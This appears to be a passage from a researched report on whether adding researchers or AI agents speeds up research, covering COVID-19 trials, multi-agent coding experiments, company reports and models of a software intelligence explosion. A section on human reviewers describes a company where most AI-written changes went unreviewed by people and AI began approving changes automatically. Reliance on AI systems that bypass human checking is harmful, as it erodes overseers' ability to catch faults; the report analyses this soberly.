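More staff could have made the trial faster. It recruited only about 15 percent of eligible patients, ranging from 3 percent at the worst hospital to 80 percent at the best. Gkekas and colleagues consider adding two research nurses at each hospital, 352 in all, which would cost about £14 million for a year. They cite an estimate that if the trial had recruited 50 percent of eligible patients, it could have reached its target by April 1 and announced the result on April 9, saving at least 2,620 more lives.

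That date is too early, because the trial measured deaths over 28 days and a patient who joined on April 1 would have been followed until April 29. If the analysis had then taken eight days, as it did in June, the result would have come on May 7, about 40 days sooner than it did. The worst of Britain's first wave was over by then, so the nurses would have saved fewer lives than estimated, unless an early look at the data had given a convincing result sooner. Even so, 40 days is a large gain from adding 352 nurses, whereas adding 352 scientists to design their own trials would probably have slowed RECOVERY.

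### Research on other diseases

Scientists who worked on COVID-19 had less time for other subjects, but what they gave up is hard to measure. Ioannidis and colleagues could not tell whether the scientists they studied had abandoned earlier projects or were working more.

In 2022, Massimo Riccaboni and Luca Verginer used 3.6 million papers to estimate the pandemic's effect on life sciences research. They compared topics close to COVID-19 with unrelated ones before and after the pandemic began. Publications on unrelated topics fell by 10 to 12 percent, and published clinical trials fell by 24 percent. Grants also moved toward COVID-19.

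These figures probably overstate the harm to other research from scientists switching to COVID-19, because lockdowns closed laboratories and interrupted trials whether or not anyone changed subject, and journals rushed COVID-19 papers into print ahead of others. A physicist who wrote one letter about face masks displaced almost no other research, but a hospital that moved its research nurses from a cancer trial to a COVID-19 trial may have delayed the cancer results by months. Such delays deserve more attention than the number of papers. Weak COVID-19 papers also took up the time of peer reviewers, who were in short supply.

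### Whether a wide search was worth the waste

But nobody knew in early 2020 which field would produce something useful. Gavi repeats an estimate that dexamethasone may have saved a million lives in the nine months after the announcement. If that figure is even roughly right, one such discovery could justify many failed projects. Nature's editorial on the pivot penalty, as Academica summarizes it, also argued that research institutions should encourage scientists to explore new fields.

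Some newcomers contributed a great deal. According to BioPharma Dive, RECOVERY took its design from the "large simple trial," which studies one or two questions in a great many patients and is more common in heart disease research. Martin Landray, one of the two professors on the bus, had spent much of his career on such trials. In July 2020 the physicist Lidia Morawska and the physician Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, for health agencies to recognize that the virus could spread through the air in a room. Many of the supporters were engineers and chemists who studied airborne particles. They understood better than most infectious-disease doctors how long small droplets stay in the air, and the World Health Organization was slow to accept that they were right.

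In both cases the newcomers studied an unfamiliar disease using a method they already knew, much as Geoffrey Taylor had applied his knowledge of fluids at Los Alamos. A measure based on journals might record a large pivot when an aerosol physicist starts citing medical papers, even if her work has hardly changed. The average penalty is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular outsider will be useful. A better guide would be whether the outsider has a skill that nobody already in the field has.

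A wide search is also much easier to justify for ideas than for trials. *Combination therapies for COVID-19* counted 744 treatments in 2,879 trials. To detect a benefit as small as dexamethasone's, researchers would have needed about 3,700 patients for each treatment, or some 2.8 million in all, even if every trial had shared one control group. Thousands of scientists could propose drugs or test them on cells without getting in each other's way, but somebody had to choose a few of those drugs to test in hospitals.

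The people who chose which drugs to test could have chosen wrongly. In early 2020 the World Health Organization advised against routinely giving steroids to COVID-19 patients, and a cautious committee might have left dexamethasone out. The organizers of the RECOVERY trial included it because doctors disagreed about steroids, and because the drugs shared one control group, so adding another cost fairly little.

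## What has been measured when AI agents are added to research and engineering

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a browser. A company can add one just by starting another copy of a model it already has, whereas the scientists who switched to COVID-19 research had to learn a new field. Experimenters can also run the same project several times with different numbers of agents, which nobody could do with the staff of Los Alamos. Most of these experiments use software tasks that last hours, so they provide little evidence about how long a large research program would take.

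Experiments that vary the number of agents measure the return to adding more of them. Most evidence from companies instead compares work before and after people began using agents, which measures the return to having any agents at all. That return can be large even if adding another thousand agents would achieve nothing.

### One budget divided among several agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with small teams on six kinds of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A journal published the work in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. In the simplest kind of team, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In another, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the results. In a third, the agents debated until they agreed,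 and in a fourth, they had a lead but could also talk among themselves.

The table gives one agent's average success rate and the relative change when a team did the same task.

| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Agents under a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
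| Operating a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis suited a team because one agent could study news and regulation while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team with a lead gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages.

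Kim and colleagues set that budget at about 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per attempt, whether one agent or several took part. This is a good way to compare kinds of organization, but a director who hires people normally spends more in total. It is as if the penicillin program had paid for each new chemist by cutting the others' hours. The losses in the table therefore show that dividing a fixed budget among agents can be harmful, but not that adding agents with their own budgets would be.

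Kim and colleagues also estimated that errors multiplied 17.2 times among independent agents but only 4.4 times under a lead, which could catch a mistake before it reached the final answer. These figures are based on the amount of text in the agents' records and estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, rather than how often teams failed. Across all six tasks, independent teams failed about 63 percent of the time and single agents about 53 percent, so the teams' failure rate was only about 1.2 times as high.

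A team helps less when a single agent is already good at the task, and this finding held up best under the study's statistical checks. When a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, adding agents usually made results worse. This rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in the two software benchmarks, which tested repairing programs and typing commands. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones can do more of these tasks alone, so teams would have to attempt harder tasks to be useful.

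In a smaller test with two Google models, the researchers varied the number of agents from one to nine. The weaker model did best with seven agents, while debating teams of the stronger model did best with fewer. The researchers concluded that when more than three or four agents share a fixed budget, each has too little left for its own reasoning. Later experiments used far larger teams and increased the budget with team size.

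### Steps that depend on one another

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured the time saved by adding agents. They gave teams of one to five agents three sets of 20 small programming tasks. In the first set, 18 tasks were independent; in the second, 10 formed a chain; in the third, 16 depended on others. Based on the researchers' estimates of how much of each set could run in parallel, Amdahl's law implies that five agents could be at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one, respectively.

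The gains followed that order, from largest on the independent tasks to almost nothing on the most dependent ones. Even on the independent tasks, teams stayed well below the limit, mainly because of two of the three models. The researchers had assigned every task in these tests in advance. When they let the agents choose their own tasks, the agents sometimes overwrote each other's files or waited for a slow agent to finish.

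Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes the computer scientist Diyi Yang, who says the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job. Adding a second agent creates only one pair that has to communicate, so the number of possible conversations explains little of this loss. Yang blames the agents' weak social skills, which better training might improve.

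In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026), AI agents rebuilt Python libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. On one library, a manager with four agents passed 31.7 percent of the tests, while a single agent passed 3.5 percent, but the team took 4.6 times as long. On an easier library, both passed every test, and the team took 15 percent longer. When a team working on a third library was increased to eight agents, it changed more files but did not make steady progress, and the manager divided the work less carefully.

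Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, had more success with eight agents. Their system makes agents settle conflicting changes as they arise, while each agent still has access to the reasons for its own change. Raising the maximum from two agents to eight increased the number of libraries that passed at least 99 percent of their tests from 7 to 10 out of 16. The cost rose from $199 to $429, roughly in proportion to the improvement in the scores. The extra agents did not shorten the total time, which stayed at about 13 hours.

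### Which jobs to give the extra agents

Adding agents can help with one stage of a project but not another. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 programs in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. The agents had a working copy of each program and its instructions, but not its code, and had to write a new program that behaved the same way.

A lead agent using a strong model worked with 2, 4, 8 or 16 helpers using a cheaper model. When the helpers explored the original program before the lead wrote any code, the score kept rising as helpers were added, from 3.2 percent above a single agent's with two helpers to 7.1 percent above it with sixteen. When the helpers wrote or tested code, the score stopped improving after four. Each extra explorer could discover something different about the program, but extra coders only divided it into more files for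 the lead to put together.

This pattern depends on what is scarce. In a second set of tasks, the agents received an outline of the code and the tests, so there was less to discover, and helpers were most useful for writing code. A director at Los Alamos faced a similar choice between adding physicists and adding machinists.

Teams made up entirely of the strong model scored higher than one agent, but they cost three to seven times as much and, depending on how they worked, took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. These figures show that a team may finish later because it takes on more work. They do not show that a team would be slower to reach a given standard, since the single agent never reached the teams' average score. Letting agents message each other during the work did not raise the score, and the weakest model did worse with messaging.

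In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for the best team size by having between 1 and 32 agents build web applications. Teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent. This is weak evidence for a best team size, because an agent that does less work also uses fewer tokens, and total token use kept rising as agents were added. The researchers then built a version of Mills's surgical team, with a coordinator and specialists. Its work was competitive in quality with that of the systems they compared it with, and it used a similar number of tokens, but it was slower.

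### Up to a thousand agents

The largest team in these experiments, in *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), had 1,024 agents. The study took the five hardest programs from the set that Samway and colleagues used. The teams had no lead, because one agent cannot assign and check the work of hundreds. Each agent announced a task, did it, tested the result and merged it into a shared copy, then looked for another task. Every team had six hours, so larger teams also used more computing power.

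| Agents | Average share of tests passed, five programs | Share passed, pandoc | Time to pass 30% of pandoc's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% | More than 2 hours |
| 8 | 20.7% | Not stated | By 90 minutes |
| 32 | 26.5% | Not stated | By 60 minutes |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% | By 30 minutes |
| 1,024 | Not tested | 55.1% | Not stated |

Pandoc converts documents from one format to another. The last column gives the time each team took to reach the same point. With 16 times as many agents, a team of 128 got there about three times as fast as a team of 8, which corresponds to a duplication exponent, λ, of about 0.4. This estimate is rough because it comes from a single program that was checked only every half hour. It is a little below the range of 0.49 to 0.64 implied by the output of human open-source teams.

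The marginal return fell steeply at the largest sizes. Between 1 and 128 agents, each extra agent raised pandoc's final score by about 0.13 percentage points. Between 128 and 1,024, each raised it by less than 0.005 points, about 29 times less. Across the five programs together, though, going from 8 to 32 agents added slightly more per agent than going from 1 to 8.

Zhan and colleagues saw the agents develop habits that larger organizations need. With eight agents, pairs agreed on who would do what. With 128, agents chose reviewers who knew the relevant code, and two of them devised a merging procedure that others adopted. With 1,024, some specialized in merging other agents' work. The researchers did not plan this division of labor, since they had given every agent the same instructions. These habits probably explain how the team could grow so large without getting worse, but they also took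 agents away from writing the program.

### A hundred agents in ten teams

In another experiment, described in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 12 tasks, such as speeding up graphics-processor code for part of a neural network or writing a proof that a computer can check. The agents worked for 12 hours, and a program scored every attempt. On four of the tasks, the researchers tried single teams of up to 100 agents, which shared notes on a forum. The score fell on all four when the team grew from 64 agents to 100.

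The results may differ from those for pandoc because the tasks differ. A large program contains thousands of features, so a new agent can usually find one that nobody is working on. A fast routine for one neural-network calculation is a single piece of work, and agents that read the same notes tend to settle on the same approach. Zhan and colleagues also used a stronger model and better tools for merging work, so comparing the two experiments cannot show which difference was responsible.

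The 100 agents could instead have worked alone, with the scoring program picking the best result. This is the parallel-paths strategy, and Wang and colleagues give a formula for how well it works. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts will on average score about

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

when N is large. Going from 50 attempts to 100 raises this by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the experiment, 50 independent agents had already achieved between 81 and 100 percent of the gain that 100 achieved.

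Ten teams of ten agents did better, scoring 8 to 30 percent higher than one team of 100 on the four tasks and beating 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12. When the task was to turn a mathematical argument into a checkable proof, the best independent agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. Members of a team could learn from each other, while separate teams could still try different ideas. A director with one good team of ten would apparently gain more by starting a second team than by enlarging the first.

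Wang and colleagues also tested directly whether an extra agent can replace extra time. On a task of classifying the points in a network, one agent averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. A team of two working for six hours, which is also twelve agent-hours, scored several points higher. Here adding an agent saved at least half the time, which Brooks would not have expected from adding a programmer.

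*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports on four tasks in which attempts can be scored automatically, including a small piece of machine-learning research. Four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of the tasks, by 21 percent on a programming contest problem, but no better on the machine-learning research. Their progress also slowed. On the contest problem, the second half of the budget improved the average best score by only 1.2 percent. Having agents discard their old notes and start afresh helped, so some of the slowdown came from the agents' history rather than from a lack of agents.

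### Human reviewers

In a company, people usually have to check what the agents produce. A developer submits a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reads before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose management had called for twice as much output. The developers' merged pull requests reached 2.09 times the baseline, and AI came to write about 90 percent of all pull requests.

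The company's total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

These percentages imply that human reviewers handled about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, or nearly 60 percent more per reviewer, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Late in the study, the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically, which shortened the wait for a human reviewer. This meant accepting less human checking, and any resulting harm might not be apparent until a fault appears.

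Reviewing AI-written code also took longer. After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments and took 22 percent longer from submission to merging than others, after the researchers adjusted for the author, the month and the size of the change. They were as likely to be accepted as other pull requests. They were about 56 percent larger, so developers probably did not reach the target only by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

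The study measures the combined effect of having any agents and of a demand from management. It does not show what would have happened with twice as many agents. But if people had still read 89 percent of the pull requests, the company would have needed about twice as many reviewers or twice as much time from each, and any further increase in agents would have added to that load.

Open-source projects give a less alarming picture, on average. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 collections of AI research code from 224 organizations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few heavy AI users may account for it.

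People reviewed fewer than 30 percent of the pull requests from developers who ran whole fleets of agents, compared with about 50 percent for the same kind of developer in early 2024, before such fleets existed. This comparison bears more directly on the effect of adding more agents, because these developers use the most. Their work was already reviewed less closely than other developers' work before they had agents, so the fleets explain only part of the difference between the two groups.

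*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. About two-thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing, and reviewers passed these faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members. One would expect a careful project to check non-owners' changes more closely, though some may have been too minor to need much attention.

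### More code than releases

Merging more code does not necessarily give users a better program. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's account of their work, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

Amdahl's law shows how such a gap can arise without anyone wasting effort. Suppose writing code takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast but speeds up nothing else. Releases then come 1.3 times as fast, the increase Demirer and colleagues found. Even instant coding would make releases only about 1.6 times as fast. The 36 percent is chosen to fit their result, but it is plausible, since Brooks allowed a sixth of the schedule for coding and a quarter for testing components.

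The remaining time goes into deciding what to build, reviewing changes, testing the whole program and preparing it for users. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers were busier and slower but accepted AI-written changes as often as other changes, which suggests that review accounts for only part of the gap. If the same is true elsewhere, most of the extra code enters the program, and much of the gap must arise after that.

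Part of the gap between coding activity and releases may not be a loss. With 2.8 times the activity and 1.3 times the releases, each release contains more than twice as much coding activity. Some of that may be improvements that users value, but it may also be longer code that does the same job, or features nobody asked for. The downloads suggest that the extra activity added little that users value, but they are a weak test because people who already have a program do not need a second copy when it improves.

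These results again compare work with and without AI, so they do not show how adding more agents would affect releases. A team already waiting for reviewers and testers would probably gain little from more agents.

### Translating Bun and doing open-ended research

One large job avoided most of these delays. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its developers originally wrote it in the language Zig. News came in July 2026 that about 50 AI workflows running in parallel had translated it into Rust in 11 days. If one workflow could have done the same work alone, it would have needed about 550 days.

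Translating a program is unusually easy to divide among agents. The old program specifies what the new one must do, so nobody has to agree on a design first. An agent translating one file can look up how the other files behave in the original instead of waiting for their translations. Bun's tests are mostly written in JavaScript or a closely related language, so the same tests can check both the old version and the Rust version. The Rust compiler also reports many mistakes at once, and different agents can fix them. The hardest part to divide is the final stage, when all the translated files have to work together.

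The port shows that 50 workflows can be useful on a suitable job. Nobody repeated the job with 25 or 100, so the fiftieth workflow's contribution is unknown. The 550 days are an upper limit on the labor, since some workflows may have waited or redone each other's work.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another company's model did no better on one of the questions. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the agents struggled to judge what to investigate and what the results meant, rather than to write code.

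Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether more agents would have helped. A hundred attempts might well include a good one, but an expert would have to find it. If reading and checking each attempt took a day, that would take the expert about five months of work. With Bun, a computer could run the tests in far less time. The return to extra agents in research therefore depends partly on how easily someone can recognize a good result. Penicillin research had a similar difference, since it was easier to improve the yield from mold than to tell how close a failed synthesis had come.

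### What the companies report

AI companies have the most experience with large numbers of agents, but most of what they publish is their own account of their work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these reports. Anthropic states that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. OpenAI reports using AI in practically every part of the company, and Google reports using it in almost all work that involves writing code.

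The share of code written by AI is hard to convert into time saved. If Anthropic's engineers wrote as much as before, a share of 80 percent would mean five times as much code in total. If the total stayed the same, the engineers would have written a fifth as much and had time for other things. Either outcome could be valuable, but neither measures how much faster the research went.

A more relevant measure is Anthropic's index of research automation, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its models complete with only high-level human supervision. The estimate rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders have little way to check whether the ratings are too generous. The index also measures who did the work rather than how much faster it was done, so a task that a model completes counts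 even if a person would have finished it just as soon.

OpenAI's figures, reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), show that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If, hypothetically, each of a thousand agent tasks needed ten minutes of a researcher's attention, the agents would occupy about 20 researchers for a full working day. Adding agents without making them more reliable would increase the number of researchers needed in proportion.

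Anthropic also reports running roughly 30,000 agents at once, far more than in any of the published experiments, but it has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. Because the company sells these systems and has reason to report large benefits, this finding deserves more weight than its favorable ones. The finding still allows for a substantial gain, such as 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues infer from engineers' reports that research productivity has been rising with each improvement in the models, though not fast enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

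The absence of a doubling suggests that 30,000 agents are worth far fewer than 30,000 researchers. A company with 3,000 researchers and a λ of 0.5 (both invented figures) would need the equivalent of 9,000 more to double its pace. If 30,000 agents have not doubled it, each adds less than a third as much research labor as a person. The agents may be better researchers than this calculation implies if some of them were doing other work, or if a shortage of computing power for experiments held back the pace.

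## Would abundant AI researchers meet the same limits?

People still choose and check much of what today's agents do, which may be one reason 30,000 agents have not doubled Anthropic's pace. Future agents might do a researcher's whole job. If they cost no more to run than today's models, one company could have millions of them. Chan and colleagues base this on two estimates: OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation leaves no computing power for customers. But even two million would be hundreds of times the few thousand researchers at a leading AI company.

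### How copies differ from recruits

A new copy of a model needs very little on-the-job training. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that it can start with the same knowledge as an existing copy and have access to the same code and experiment records. It presumably won't leave to start a competing company. Copies therefore avoid the loss that Los Alamos suffered whenever a machinist quit, and most of the ramp-up time behind Brooks's law.

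Coordination should also become easier, though it is unclear by how much. Los Alamos had only one Robert Bacher, who sat on both boards and several committees. A company could run many copies of its best AI coordinator, but those copies would still have to agree with one another. Trammell expects a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. After that, the number would rise only as further research found better ways to divide and combine the work.

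Duplication could be worse among copies of one AI model than among people, because the copies tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. In the earlier example of parallel paths, five teams that each tried a different approach had a 67 percent chance of at least one success. Any number of copies that all choose the same approach and make the same errors would have only a single team's 20 percent chance. Trammell thinks companies could eventually train models to differ from one another more than people do, but says they differ much less today.

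Copies of a model can also think faster than people do. Their speed can shorten chains of reasoning, which adding people cannot do. If a proof takes a mathematician 30 days, a model that thinks ten times as fast (an invented figure) would need three. Some of the serial share of a project staffed by people is time spent thinking, so that share overstates the limit for AI researchers.

### Training runs

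AI researchers that think faster would still have to wait for experiments to finish. A company makes a new model through a training run, a long computation that gradually adjusts the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Chan and colleagues report that the largest runs can take three months or more. Much of the computation has to happen in order, because each adjustment starts from the result of the last. With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once and speed up a single run somewhat, but Trammell argues that shortening a run substantially requires better technology, such as faster chips.

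However many chips a company has, it cannot avoid waiting for experiments by trying every possible model at once. Trammell imagines a model with 10 trillion parameters, each either 0 or 1. It would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, and storing them all would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to use the results of some experiments to choose the next ones.

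AI researchers can sometimes shorten training runs. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, a three-month run takes six weeks. But the company might use the saved computation to train a more capable model instead, and competition gives it a strong reason to. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run and work on the next model while the current one trains, so a three-month run does not delay every improvement by three months. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much these long runs would slow automated research.

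### Computing power for experiments

Researchers also need experimental compute, the computing power they use to test ideas. Physicists at the Radiation Laboratory did not need radar equipment to think, but AI agents and their experiments both run on chips, so a company that runs more agents may have to run fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10 percent. OpenAI has since reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. It did not give the share itself, which may still be small.

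Whether abundant labor can make up for scarce computing power depends on how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers who cannot get more chips can keep speeding up progress by thinking harder and choosing better experiments. If σ is below 1, this helps only up to a limit, and if σ is near zero, the scarcer input determines the rate of progress.

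Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of chips and staff between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. When they counted all research computing, σ was 2.58, which means that labor easily replaces computing. But when they counted only how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

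The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. The estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that it was nine times training computing in 2024, although the two figures may define training differently. The exact ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. Assuming a constant ratio weakens the second version most, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

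In the first version, better software relieves the shortage by letting a company run more experiments on the same chips. It doesn't in the second, because the same improvement also goes into the company's largest models, and experiments have to grow with those models to stay useful. Much then depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale tend to need the most computing power to find and confirm. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones, so a million agents who could test it only on tiny models might have underestimated it.

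Even if σ is below 1, the limit may be high. Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research at a research organization called Forethought, gives an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* With σ at about 0.83, unlimited AI labor would make software progress about 30 times as fast. A standard formula gives nearly the same result if labor and computing power start with equal weight:

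pace = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here C is experimental compute and L is labor, each measured relative to today. If C stays at 1 and L grows without limit, the pace approaches 32 when σ is 0.83 but only 2 when σ is 0.5. With a hundred times the labor, the pace is 6 in the first case and still about 2 in the second. A modest change in σ is therefore enough to turn a temporary spurt into an enormous one, and the best available data are not enough to tell whether σ is above or below 1.

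### What r measures

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes the rate of software progress as

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β).

Cunningham and colleagues start from this growth model, with research effort R in place of the number of researchers and a constant δ that only sets the units. A is the level of technology, R^λ allows for duplication, and the last term describes how past progress affects new progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δR^λ A^(−β). If β is 1 and effort stays the same, every doubling of A halves this growth rate, because ideas have become harder to find.

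A human laboratory has to hire more people to keep the growth rate up. Once AI does all the research, better software can supply the extra effort. Suppose doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

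The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. An r of 1.5 means that software doubles one and a half times for each doubling of the total research effort that has gone into it. If r is above 1, fully automated research accelerates, at least until something else holds it back. If r is 1, growth continues at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, growth slows.

### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared progress in three fields of AI with growth in the number of researchers, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had earlier put r between 1 and 4 in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 in Forethought's *How quick and big would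 a software intelligence explosion be?*. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess programs in 2024 and estimated r at less than 1. Tadepalli compares these estimates with his own.

| Estimate | Based on | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
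| Tadepalli | Cost of running and training models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range excludes values below 1. The estimate for Ho and Whitfill's third field is just as uncertain, with a range of 0.38 to 2.71.

Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true value of r could differ. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published in each field, so they may have missed people in neighboring fields who contributed ideas. Computing power also grew quickly in those years and may have produced some of the progress they credited to researchers, which would make their estimate of r too high. But most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make r too low. Most also measure the cost of training a model, while the number of AI researchers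 depends on the cost of running one. Ho and Whitfill say the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises a similar concern about software progress, on which every estimate of r depends.

Chan and colleagues nevertheless calculate what would follow if r stayed at these levels and nothing else limited progress. Ho and Whitfill's figures average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 across the three fields. At those values, each doubling of software quality makes progress 1.31 times as fast. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it has recently, and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

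A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe for people or AI copies who all start at once. It would mean twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, with no net loss to duplication. Tadepalli assumes that λ is at most 1, as do Whitfill and Wu. λ affects the timing even if r is right. If λ is 0.5 and r is unchanged, β is 0.36, and each doubling of software makes progress only 1.10 times as fast. The same calculation then gives about 44 months to reach ten times today's pace. The change would still be dramatic, but governments and companies would have more than two extra years to prepare.

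### A hundred times the labor

The history behind these estimates cannot show what a sudden jump in labor would do. When research effort and software both grow at steady rates, their growth rates determine the ratio r = λ/β but not λ itself. For example, r is 1.25 if λ is 1 and β is 0.8, and also if λ is 0.25 and β is 0.2. A company that increased its staff at a steady rate would have the same record of progress in both cases. But if it suddenly had a hundred times the labor, its pace would rise a hundredfold in the first case and only 3.2-fold in the second.

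Cunningham and colleagues warn that their method of measuring r works only while progress is roughly steady. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, so a hundredfold increase would take about five and a half years. In that time, managers could reorganize teams, newcomers could learn from earlier work, and engineers could build better tools. A company that made the same increase in one week with AI researchers would have to use them with the organization and tools it already had.

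Trammell thinks the usual models wrongly assume that enough researchers can produce progress at any speed. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He proposes that the tools for dividing and combining research limit how many researchers a company can use at once. If those tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual predictions still hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise further.

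The table shows what a hundredfold increase in labor would do without such a ceiling. In the last column, a training run or some other step that nobody can shorten takes up a quarter of the original schedule.

| λ | Pace of the work that researchers can divide | Pace of the whole project, a quarter of the calendar fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 32 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 3.1 times |
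| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |

Human open-source teams had values of about 0.49 to 0.64, and the agents that rebuilt pandoc had about 0.4. Neither group was doing AI research, but these figures make the middle row's value more plausible than the 1.40 that Chan and colleagues used.

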